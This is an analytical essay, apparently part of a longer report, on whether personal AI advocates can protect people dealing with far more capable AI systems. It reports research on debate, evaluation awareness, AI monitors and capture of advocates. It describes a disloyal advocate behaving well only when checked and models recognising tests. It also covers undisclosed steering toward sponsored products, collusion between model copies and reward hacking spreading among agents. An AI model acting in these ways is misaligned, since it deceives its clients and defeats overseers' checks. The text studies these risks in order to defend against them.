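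Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, makes the largest claim for personal AI advocates. *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), which he describes as quick guesses, addresses the worry that most people will lose their influence over society once AI makes their labour worthless. He thinks this problem would be mostly solved if everyone had a competitive AI representative loyal to them. It could invest their savings as skilfully as a large fund does, and warn them that shareholders were losing control of a company or that voters were about to lose control of a government. It would also point out when they might change their minds on reflection, unless they asked it not to. People would need these representatives while they still had power to defend.

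Several readers were unconvinced. One argued that until AI is extremely capable, corporations and governments will get more out of it than ordinary people can, because they have skilled staff working on it full time. By the time users' skill no longer matters, this reader argued, ordinary people will already have lost. The reader also asked what a representative could do for a labourer whom robots had replaced and who had nothing to bargain with. Another replied that the powerful are not a single group, and that rival factions would need allies.

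The woman can still withhold her permission, which gives her advocate some leverage as long as the system aims to treat her and can't go ahead without it.

Other proposals are more modest. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) suggests that AI agents could give house buyers cheap help with negotiation, and take part in public consultations on behalf of people who would otherwise go unheard. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough note from a research organisation, describes several tools to help people make decisions they will still endorse later. One would prepare a short briefing on a decision and let the user open any part of it for more detail. Another would act as a patient coach, asking questions to help her separate what she wants from what she thinks she ought to want. A third, a "guardian angel," would watch for choices she might seriously regret and interrupt before she made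 them. Forethought warns that similar tools could manipulate people or restrict their choices.

Shulman expects AI advisers to eventually outperform humans on politics, forecasting and even philosophy. In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, he says they could have sped up the response to COVID-19, for instance by showing officials which delays were holding up vaccine trials. He sees trust as the main difficulty. Someone who asks ChatGPT how the government should regulate OpenAI has reason to doubt an answer that favours OpenAI.

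Shulman's solution is for political opponents to each train a model to predict events accurately, examine its internal workings to find out what it represents as true, and compare the results. If the results matched, people on both sides would have a reason to believe them, much as scientists of every religion agree about the age of the dinosaurs. Shulman grants that a bystander without technical skill might still be unable to tell a real result from a fake. The woman would be such a bystander. His method also requires predictions that people can check, which excludes predictions about the part of the effect that no human can observe.

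### Kulveit's objection

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, had also recommended that people have AI delegates to speak for them. But his *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement* (2025) argues that these delegates won't be enough, because states and corporations will have them too. If every citizen has a loyal AI, the US government will probably have one as well.

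The representatives are also unlikely to be equal. Large organisations can already afford better lawyers than most people can, and Kulveit argues that AI could increase this advantage. A corporation today relies on human brains, and if its decisions are only as good as those of its cleverest employee, an outsider can sometimes outwit it. An individual relying on a cheap model would lose that chance against a corporation running the best model available with as much computing power as it wanted. Corporations may also gain more than individuals from moving their thinking to machines, because they now lose a lot by spreading it across thousands of people who misunderstand one another.

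Even if everyone had equally capable AIs, a corporation could design its AIs to share information and pursue one plan, while the AIs representing a million people would each serve a different client. Kulveit thinks people therefore need something like a state committed to keeping its citizens powerful, though individual AI representatives would still help a little.

Greenblatt and Kulveit disagree less than their titles suggest. Greenblatt describes what would happen if everyone had a *competitive* representative, while Kulveit doubts that everyone would have one. Neither offers much evidence about how large a gap in ability a client could tolerate. Kulveit says researchers urgently need to study this. He also says his own group had to cut back its experiments on bargaining between AIs for lack of money.

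But the woman doesn't have to outwit the system, because she can refuse. A weak advocate is enough to protect someone who can refuse without losing much, as long as the other side doesn't persuade the advocate to change its position.

Coordination problems are a greater threat to her than they first appear. Suppose the treatment also makes people work faster, and employers start to prefer those who have had it. Each person's advocate might then rightly advise them to accept, even though they would all have preferred that nobody did. *Agentic AI* (2026) makes the general point that giving individual users more power can set their interests against one another. Loyal advocates could each give good advice and still leave their clients worse off, unless they could also arrange for their clients to refuse together.

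### Anthropic's experiment with stronger and weaker agents

One experiment has measured the effects of giving some people better AI representatives than others. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco let AI agents buy and sell belongings for them for a week in December 2025. The company's model Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agent should behave. Each agent had $100 to spend. The agents then posted items, haggled and closed deals in ordinary language, without consulting the employees.

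The researchers ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest. Only one of the four, an all-Opus market, was real, and participants didn't know which until they had filled in a survey about all four. Its agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people then met to hand over the goods.

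| Outcome | Difference made by having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed | About 2 more per person |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that an item sold | About 7 percentage points higher, not statistically significant |
| Satisfaction with deals, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |
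| Fairness of deals, where 4 is fair to both sides | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |

The average price was about $20, so people with the weaker model lost roughly an eighth of the price on each trade. Some gaps were much larger. The same broken folding bike, with the same buyer and seller, went for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. Haiku asked $40 for a lab-grown ruby and accepted $35 after the buyer bargained. Opus asked $60 for it and got $65 because several buyers competed.

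People didn't seem to notice the difference. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they started with higher asking prices.

The agents made some odd mistakes. One judged its user's taste correctly but bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Another chatted about having just moved into a new place, as though it were a person. The agent trying to buy the bike told the whole market that it had up to $100 to spend, which few human buyers would do.

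Anthropic calls the study a pilot. The participants were volunteers from an AI company, trading with colleagues in a friendly market for small sums, and only 52 of the 69 finished the survey. The fairness scale ran from unfair to one party to unfair to the other. If its ends stood for the buyer and the seller, a person's losses on purchases and on sales would have partly cancelled out in the average, weakening the fairness result. The satisfaction ratings don't have this problem, but the sample is too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. The price differences are better established, because the researchers assigned the models at random and compared the same items.

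Scaling these figures up to a superintelligent system bargaining with a much weaker advocate would be a mistake, because Opus and Haiku came from the same company and the same generation, and nobody knows whether the disadvantage grows steadily with the gap in capability or levels off. For ordinary goods, the disadvantage probably has a ceiling. If the bike's buyer had a firm limit of $100, no seller, however capable, could have got $101 out of an agent that respected it.

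The woman has no such limit to give her advocate, because she doesn't know what avoiding the unnamed effect is worth to her. A stronger negotiator could not only get a better price within her limits but also change those limits, by persuading her advocate that the effect was good for her. The experiment didn't test this, since everyone in it understood the goods being traded, such as a bike. But people with the weaker model were about as satisfied as the others, even with deals on physical objects, which suggests that she shouldn't take her own satisfaction as evidence that her advocate did well.

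### May anyone build a loyal mind?

An advocate capable enough to deal with a superintelligent system might itself be a digital mind whose interests matter morally. If so, its developer would have created someone whose purpose in life is to serve the person it represents.

The philosopher Steve Petersen has defended this kind of design, arguing that it would be permissible to create people, artificial or organic, who by nature want to do work that others find unpleasant. On his view, a robot that loves doing laundry isn't a slave to it. The design didn't deprive the robot of a different life, since it wouldn't otherwise have existed, and humans don't choose their basic desires either. On this view, an advocate that most enjoyed protecting its client would have a good life and an interesting job.

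Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza object to building such minds. They hold that an AI that deserves as much moral consideration as a human should have self-respect and be free to explore values other than those its makers chose. They especially worry that people will want to create AIs that cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. Adam Bales argues that if an AI has moral status, designing it to be a willing servant violates its autonomy. Its willingness doesn't remove the problem, because the design produced that willingness.

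The woman's case lends some support to the critics. If a treatment changed what she wanted, her later gladness would be a poor defence of it, and an advocate's contentment is an equally poor defence of its design. Petersen could reply that the treatment would override values she already had, while the advocate never had any values other than those it was designed with. That difference is real, but parents who somehow raised a child to want nothing except to serve the neighbours would wrong the child, even if it had never wanted anything else.

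A human lawyer's loyalty is more limited. She puts her client first at work but has her own life outside it, and she can refuse an instruction or resign. A digital advocate could have similar freedoms, perhaps with a rule that it must give notice and can't leave in the middle of a decision. This seems fairer to the advocate, but it would give the woman less certainty, because an advocate free to develop its own values might come to sympathise with other digital minds, including the one making the offer.

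Her right to dismiss the advocate would also become harder to use. If dismissing it meant ending someone's existence, she might keep an advocate she no longer trusted. The developer would therefore have to make sure that a dismissed advocate could continue to exist without her.

The simplest solution would be to build advocates with no interests of their own, if that is possible at the level of ability she needs. Nobody yet has a reliable way to tell whether a system has interests, so developers might wrongly believe they had succeeded.

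### The treatment offer with an advocate

Suppose the woman finds an advocate that had no part in making the offer and charges her the same whatever she decides. It starts by interviewing her, for much longer than ten minutes, about what she would do with twenty more years and what she would hate to lose. She says she would rather give up some of those years than feel differently about her children.

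The advocate then asks the system for the records of earlier patients, the design of the treatment and private conversations with people who have had it. The system may be able to tell another AI things that it can't put into human language. If the advocate understands them, someone on her side knows what the effect is. If it doesn't, it has to tell her so.

Next it questions the system, roughly as a mental capacity advocate questions a hospital. It asks why the effect has to be permanent, what the system gains if she accepts, and whether there is another way to get the same benefit. It checks the answers against the records and gives her the ones she can use.

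The advocate then negotiates, perhaps asking for a smaller first dose, or for the offer to stay open for two years while she sees how other patients get on. Suppose it learns that the system could also make a version without the unnamed effect, which would give her fourteen extra years instead of twenty. That treatment would leave her as she is, and she can understand it and validly consent to it.

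The advocate gives her a one-page briefing on the three options: the original treatment, the milder one and no treatment. It says that it can't describe the original treatment's effect, but gives its own estimate of how likely she is to welcome that effect. She can ask for more detail on any part, and she makes the decision herself, taking as long as she likes. If she goes ahead, the advocate checks on her after six months, one year and two years, as a donor's hospital would.

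If there is no milder version, the advocate's estimate is the most useful thing it can give her, because it could supply the rough idea of the effect that Dougherty's account requires. But she would need a way to find out whether the advocate had worked out the estimate itself or simply accepted the system's.

A weaker advocate might also settle for fourteen years when a stronger one would have got her eighteen. Like the employees with the smaller model, she would probably never notice. But she would know what she had agreed to, which she couldn't have known if she had accepted the original offer.

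## Whether a person can check an advocate they cannot follow

The woman's advocate estimates an 80% chance that she will welcome the unnamed effect, while the system that made the offer estimates 95%. She can't work out the figure herself, so she has to decide which to believe. But an advocate that can follow the treatment must be far more capable than she is, and she may find the advocate as hard to judge as the system. This is the regress argument's objection to delegating. She can know who owns and pays the advocate without knowing whether its estimates are accurate or whether it acts in her interest.

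### What a layperson can learn about rival experts

In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a person can tell a real doctor from someone pretending to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig later argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replies that it needn't be. He considers someone who must choose between two experts and has no time to become one herself, and lists five kinds of evidence she could use.

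| Evidence | With two human doctors | With the advocate and the system |
|---|---|---|
| Their arguments | One answers every objection and the other can't | Weak, because both will have an answer to everything |
| Agreement from other experts | Four more doctors side with the first | Depends on how independent the others are |
| Ratings and credentials | One has a specialist's licence | No human can examine the part that matters most |
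| Interests and biases | One owns the clinic | Fees and ownership are easy to check, but aims acquired in training are not |
| Track record | How earlier patients fared | Good for ordinary medicine, poor for the unnamed effect |

Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a layperson can tell too. Most steps in an expert's argument are esoteric, so a layperson can rarely judge the conclusion by following the reasoning. She can still watch two experts argue. If one doctor rebuts every point and the other never manages to reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman warns that coaching can produce the same impression, and a layperson also needs some knowledge to tell a rebuttal from a change of subject. A superintelligent system would reply fluently whether or not it was right, so the woman could infer from its fluency only that it was clever.

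A layperson can make better use of evidence about an advocate's interests. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader who knew nothing about cancer could have learned something about a report's reliability from the name of its funder.

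Agreement is easy to overrate. Let H be the claim that the woman would welcome the effect. When adviser X asserts H, she should multiply the odds of H by this ratio:

P(X asserts H, if H is true) / P(X asserts H, if H is false)

If X gives the right answer 80% of the time in either case, the ratio is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and even odds become 4 to 1, or 80%. A second adviser, Y, who is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes would multiply the odds by 4 again, to 16 to 1, or 94%. But if Y repeats whatever X says, Y will agree whether H is true or false. The ratio for Y is then 1, and the woman should stay at 80%. Goldman compares such advisers to a guru's slavish followers. Even if Y copies X only some of the time, Y's agreement adds nothing if Y is as likely to follow X when X is wrong as when X is right.

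Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that this principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's proof of it relies on an illegitimate assumption. Even if this is right about human experts, the principle seems fairly safe for software. A thousand copies of one model share the same training, so their agreement is not much better evidence than the opinion of one copy.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a layperson has, because a statement that only experts can assess now may later become one that anyone can check. In 2000, only people with special knowledge could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. People can check an advocate's ordinary predictions in the same way. If it predicts that a hip will take eleven weeks to heal, the patient will know by then whether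 it was right.

Even the 80% figure can be partly checked. If the advocate gives that figure to 100 patients who accept the treatment, about 80 should later say they are glad. But the treatment may have caused their gladness, so an accurate figure wouldn't show whether the woman would welcome the effect given her current values.

### Debate between AI systems

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate, a method in which two equally capable AI systems defend opposite answers to a question and a weaker judge, who may be a person, picks the winner. Developers can also train the systems by rewarding the winner. The method depends on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) states this premise and later questions it.

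Suppose the system says that no earlier patient has lost interest in their family. The woman could never search 4,000 patient histories for a counterexample, but a rival AI could, and it might name three patients who stopped visiting their children. She then has only three histories to read. A debate can continue like this, with each side attacking a smaller part of the other's argument, until they reach a claim she can check for herself.

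Sometimes they never reach one. If the dispute depends on a claim about the unnamed effect, one system will affirm it and the other will deny it, and she will have no more reason to believe one than the other. A dishonest system could also build an argument so long and tangled that its honest opponent can detect that it contains a mistake but can't locate it. Theorists have proposed debate rules that reduce this problem of "obfuscated arguments", but the rules still require a judge who can assess some of the smaller claims.

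### What happened when people judged debates

Carro and colleagues recount that early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debates did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Another 2024 study, which used AI judges, found that when the debaters had no such text, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer directly. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when judges have to revise what they already believe.

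Two later experiments tested people who started with opinions. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Participants judged claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical masks. In some sessions, two copies of the language model GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the participant could question both. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was wrong about half the time.

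Carro and colleagues had two copies of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, debate topics that few people know much about, such as supersonic airliners and "mirror life". Accuracy before the debates was so low because they arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

| Experiment | Accuracy before and after a debate | Accuracy before and after hearing one adviser |
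|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, then 70.1% | 61.4%, then 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, then 57.6% | 51.3%, then 48.8% |

In both experiments, debate made people more accurate and a single adviser didn't, but the gains were modest. Every question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time, and the judges in the 2026 experiment did only a little better than that after hearing a debate.

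The results for single advisers are more worrying, because a woman with one advocate has only one adviser. The truth had some advantage in the COVID-19 experiment, since 74.7% of judges who started with the wrong answer changed to the right one when the adviser argued for it. But when the adviser argued for the wrong answer, only 49.3% of judges who started with the right one still had it at the end. Among judges with mainstream views who stayed wrong, confidence also rose more with a single adviser than with a debate.

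A real advocate would presumably be right much more than half the time, but a patient would still need to catch its errors. If it had been right for years, the patient would have little reason to look for them. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies of people overseeing an AI they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and finds that it is hard to give them useful help.

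The woman could improve her chances by asking several friends to watch the same debate. When Carro and colleagues combined individual judgements into group votes and gave confident judges more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debates to 65.3% afterwards. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy further, so her friends could answer separately.

It is unclear how far these results would carry over to a superintelligent debater. Each debater in the 2026 experiment had three turns of at most 100 words and defended an assigned answer instead of choosing the falsehood that people would find most convincing. The judges could understand the questions, and the answers were already known. Debate might help the woman check claims about the twenty healthy years or about how earlier patients now spend their days, but nobody has tested it on a question whose answer the judge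 couldn't understand.

### Deception Chess

Chess makes it possible to test a person's choice of advice against a real outcome. In 2023 a few volunteers tried a game called Deception Chess, in which a weak player faces a stronger computer and gets advice from three advisers who play better than the computer. One adviser is honest and the other two want the player to lose, but the player doesn't know which one is honest.

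The player won the first game. The gaps in skill were modest. On the US rating scale, the player was at very roughly 800–900, the computer at 1200–1300 and the advisers at 1500–1600. The dishonest advisers gave mostly sound advice in the first half to win the player's trust, and later the computer gave away a pawn for nothing. Near the end, the honest adviser recommended a pawn advance that involved a sacrifice but would simplify the game into an easy win. Everyone else was suspicious of it. The player found another way to win, and afterwards gave one of the liars a 70% chance of being the honest adviser.

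In the second game, the player was new to chess and the advisers were much stronger. One of the liars suggested taking a rook with a knight. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was short, and the player took the rook, lost the queen and then lost the game. Afterwards the player was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying, but this was easier to see in hindsight.

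Only two games were played, and one win out of two is statistically compatible with a true success rate of anything from about 1% to 99%. The games also differed in the players' experience and in how much stronger the advisers were than the players. The second player sometimes misread the notation and made moves that nobody had recommended. Some readers replied, fairly, that confusion and hurry belong in such a test, since people who need expert help are often confused and short of time.

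The rejected pawn advance illustrates a problem for honest advisers. Good advice from someone much more capable will sometimes look strange, and the more a person worries about deception, the more likely they are to reject such advice. The organiser, who was the honest adviser, wondered afterwards whether it would have been better to recommend moves that looked less suspicious. If the woman's advocate did this for her own good, it would be managing her reactions, which is part of what she hoped it would protect her from.

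### What a clean record proves

Since she can't follow the advocate's reasoning, the woman might fall back on its record. Suppose she starts with a 10% chance that it is disloyal. She looks at 30 cases in which someone could check its advice, and finds no errors. For simplicity, assume that a loyal advocate never makes a visible error in such cases and that a disloyal one does in 10% of them. The chance that a disloyal advocate would get through all 30 is 0.9³⁰, or about 4.2%, so the chance that hers is disloyal falls to:

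(0.1 × 0.042) / (0.1 × 0.042 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 0.5%

This is a large improvement for 30 cases, but it depends on how a disloyal advocate would behave when someone can check. If it behaves well in every such case, she would see a clean record whether or not her advocate was loyal, and the chance stays at 10%.

| How a disloyal advocate behaves in checkable cases | Chance of disloyalty after 30 clean cases | After 300 |
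|---|---|---|
| Visibly errs in 10% of them | 0.5% | Almost 0% |
| Visibly errs in 1% of them | 7.6% | 0.5% |
| Equally likely to be careless (errs in 10%) or careful (never errs) | 5.5% | 5.3% |
| Never errs | 10% | 10% |

The third row is probably closest to her real position, because she doesn't know what sort of disloyalty to expect. The first 30 clean cases rule out most of the careless advocates. After that, almost all the remaining risk comes from careful ones. More clean cases might make her feel safer, but they would barely lower the risk, which can't fall below about 5.3%.

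### Tests that a model can recognise

To be careful in this way, an advocate would have to recognize when someone could check its advice. Current models often consider whether they are being tested. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In one test, the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Testers now have to allow for this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used a simulated AI company to test whether models would sabotage safety research, and also examined whether they could tell the simulation from real use.

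An advocate that wonders whether it is being tested would spoil the woman's calculation only if it behaved differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice by Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts. But the company gave little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

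Other evidence on this is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempted models to cheat and added one line telling them the task was part of a benchmark. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a couple of days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

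*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found a gap in the opposite direction, with all six models doing worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Correctly explaining the test's purpose changed its success rate substantially, and a wrong explanation moved the rate in the opposite direction. So a test can make a model look worse than it is, perhaps because the model has misread what the testers want. An advocate tested on medical advice, however, could easily guess what a good score required.

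Testers could disguise their checks, for example by mixing old proposals with known results in with new ones. This would help with a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. It wouldn't help much with the treatment offer, because the advocate can tell from the question that nobody can check its answer about the unnamed effect. It could safely mislead her there without having to spot a test. A disloyal advocate could answer honestly about hips, blood pressure and even the twenty healthy years, and still give her a false figure for the effect.

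### Other AI systems as checkers

If people can't check the advocate, another AI might be able to. Developers typically do something similar already, using one advanced model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn in the accompanying report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

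AI judges can be more accurate than people. In the COVID-19 experiment, AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. But Carro and colleagues found that debates made some AI judges more accurate and others less accurate. GPT-5.2 improved from about 85% without a debate to 90% with one, while Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

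Checkers may also share the faults of the systems they check. The research group Epoch AI found in November 2026 that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. If the woman's checker comes from the same model family as her advocate, it may rate the advocate's advice highly because it would have given the same advice.

Adding more checkers of the same kind does little good. Carro and colleagues set up panels of three AI judges from a single model, gave some of them a false belief, and let them discuss each debate. A lone dissenter that was right gave up the correct answer 25.8% of the time, while one that was wrong switched to it only 17.7% of the time. They therefore doubt that lies are always harder to defend than to refute. In panels of different models, right dissenters gave up the correct answer 18.7% of the time and wrong ones switched to it 25.8% of the time, though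 with only three judges this difference could be chance. The benefit of mixing models was clearer in panels of seven, where discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. The woman should therefore look for a checker from a different developer, which may also help protect her if one company's advocate starts serving someone else.

### A chain of checkers

A checker that is far weaker than the advocate may miss its mistakes, but one that is equally capable is just as hard for the woman to judge. She could try to avoid this with a chain of checkers, in which a person checks an AI slightly more capable than she is, that AI checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to the advocate. Goldman describes something similar among people. Once laypeople have confirmed from someone's results that she is an expert, they can reasonably rely on her to vouch for others.

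Errors accumulate along the chain. If each check has a 95% chance of being sound and the errors are independent, all ten checks in a chain will be sound only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). To be 95% sure of the whole chain, the woman would need each check to be sound about 99.5% of the time.

Shorter steps should make each check easier, but they also require more checks. Suppose a single check across the whole gap would fail 40% of the time. If she divides the gap into ten equal steps and the failure rate falls in proportion to the step size, each check will fail 4% of the time. All ten checks will then succeed 66% of the time, hardly better than 60% for the single check. But if the failure rate falls with the square of the step size, each check will fail only 0.4% of the time, and all ten will succeed 96% of the time. So a chain is worth building only if checking gets much easier as the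 gap narrows.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes a 2025 study of four games, including debate and a search for hidden flaws in code, in which weaker systems oversaw stronger ones. Debate gave the best results for a given gap in ability, but in all four games oversight succeeded less often as the stronger system improved. The games had clear winners, so they can't show how the failure rate would change in a chain of oversight that started with a patient and ended with a superintelligent advocate.

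The calculation also treats errors as accidents. A disloyal checker could knowingly approve a disloyal system above it, and the checkers below might not be able to tell. If all the checkers had the same flaw in their training, they could all approve the same bad advice, and a second chain built from the same models would approve it too.

Machine-checked proofs need no chain of checkers, but advice about the unnamed effect isn't a proof, so the checkers would have to learn from examples what good advice looks like. People can supply examples of advice about hips and blood pressure and say which turned out well, but nobody could grade examples of advice about the effect. Even the checker just below the advocate would therefore be applying standards learned from other questions.

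## How advocates are captured and what protects them

An intermediary is captured when it comes to serve someone other than the person it represents. This happened to some of the officials who oversaw the Osage guardians, and it could happen to a personal AI advocate. The woman of sixty would have trouble noticing, because most of what she knows about the treatment comes through her advocate.

### What counts as capture

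A captured advocate's mistakes tend to favour the same party, whereas a merely incompetent advocate's mistakes, such as misreading a patient's file, should sometimes help a given clinic and sometimes hurt it. If each mistake were equally likely to help or hurt the clinic, the chance that at least nine out of ten would help it is about 1%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation for such a pattern. This test only works if someone can recognise the mistakes.

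An open conflict of interest is a known reason why an advocate might serve someone else, so it also differs from capture. If the developer earns a fee when the woman accepts, but the advice is the same as it would have been without the fee, her advocate is loyal even though she has a conflict to worry about. Capture can also happen without a conflict she could have discovered, and without anyone intending it, for instance if training left the advocate too trusting of sellers.

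### Advertising and sponsored advice

The developer's commercial interest is the route to capture with the most evidence. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test ads in ChatGPT's free version and cheapest subscription. According to *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), the ads would be clearly labeled, appear below the answers and not influence them. More expensive subscriptions would have no ads. The test would also keep ads away from sensitive subjects such as health, so the woman would not see one while discussing her treatment.

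ChatGPT's ad business was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year within 200 days, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). By October more than 100,000 advertisers had used it, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported that it reached 89 countries. The rate rose to $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), though that may have been a holiday peak. OpenAI expected about $35 billion in total revenue in 2026, so ads were still a small part of that. The University of Sydney's *OpenAI will put ads in ChatGPT* (2026) had asked whether the company's voluntary safeguards would hold once advertising became central to its business.

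None of this shows that advertisers have influenced ChatGPT's answers. But Osmundson (2026) reported in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that OpenAI already uses a language model to work out what a user wants over several turns of conversation and to run auctions for advertising space. The company can therefore estimate what someone is about to decide and what advertisers would pay to appear at that moment. A rule that OpenAI wrote and could change keeps these estimates out of ChatGPT's advice.

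Without such a rule, models can steer users towards sponsored products. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 language models act as booking assistants for a company that earned commission from certain airlines. Hidden instructions encouraged but didn't require the models to favour those airlines. Given a sponsored flight and a similar one for little more than half the price, 18 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so 83% of the time and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. But when Claude 4.5 Opus brought up a sponsored alternative, it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time.

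In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) measured how this sort of steering affects people. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as "sponsored."

| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy at spotting promoted books |
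|---|---|---|
| High placement in ordinary search results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| First place in a chatbot's list, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The labels made so little difference that it could have been chance. This is discouraging for proposals that deal with conflicts of interest by disclosing them, such as Erickson's for conversational agents. People may resist harder when more than a free book is at stake, but the woman would be less able than these readers to judge what she was getting.

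An advertiser might also target the advocate directly. *Ads for Agents* (2026) examines outside tools that serve advertisements to the AI agents using them. The client would never see these ads, and labeling them would help only if the advocate took proper account of the label.

### A state that puts its own rules first

A government could capture every advocate in its territory by changing one law. Riedl and Desai want agents to be loyal to their users within the law. This is sensible, since human lawyers may not help clients commit fraud either. But suppose a health ministry worried about pension costs ordered advocates to describe all life-extending treatments as unproven. An advocate that put the law first would describe them to the woman that way. The same order might forbid it to tell her why, whereas a human lawyer could at least hint, protest or resign.

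So far the evidence for this route concerns what models may discuss, with little on personal advice. Kapoor and colleagues noted in 2025 that some of the leading downloadable models were Chinese and would have to comply with the Communist Party's rules. They warned that although users could get round the censorship at the time, this might not last. They were also uneasy about the alternative, because access to the most capable models depended on the whims of Silicon Valley executives.

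### Persuasion by the other side

Even if its developer and its government don't interfere with it, an advocate has to listen to the party it is dealing with. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested how language models that recommend products respond to sellers' claims. The models tended to favour established brands, but claims of authority, including fabricated clinical evidence, reliably overcame this preference in head-to-head comparisons. Such claims had about the same effect as an extra 0.17 points in a product's rating, and they cost the seller nothing. Once some brands made them, brands that didn't received no recommendations, so even honest sellers had a reason to start.

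An advocate is captured when the other side can make it believe false claims at will. Believing one false claim is only a mistake. In the treatment offer, the advocate could check a claim about survival against public death records, but it could check a claim about the unnamed effect only against records that the system keeps.

### When both sides run on the same model

The other side could persuade the advocate more easily if it had a copy to test arguments on. Suppose it privately tries sales pitches on the copy, and each has a 1% chance of winning the copy over. After 300 attempts, it has a 95% chance of having found one that works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). It can then use that pitch on the real advocate, which sees it only once. Nobody has bribed or altered the advocate, and a test of its loyalty beforehand would have found nothing wrong.

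Two copies of one model may also miss the same problems, or cooperate in ways their clients wouldn't want. Kapoor and colleagues list collusion and correlated failures among the problems that agent advocates don't solve. There is little direct evidence of how serious these problems are for agents that represent people. Agents from the same developer don't always go easy on each other. Both sides in Project Deal ran on Anthropic's models, and the stronger model still got better prices. But those agents were negotiating over small purchases such as bicycles, and they couldn't rehearse against a copy of their opponent.

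### Bad habits that spread between agents

Advocates for different clients may work alongside one another, and one that cuts corners could influence the rest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how reward hacking, or cheating on a task to pass an automated check, spreads among AI agents. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents each received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the test and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task honestly.

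When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then let agents read a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, labeled to show whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

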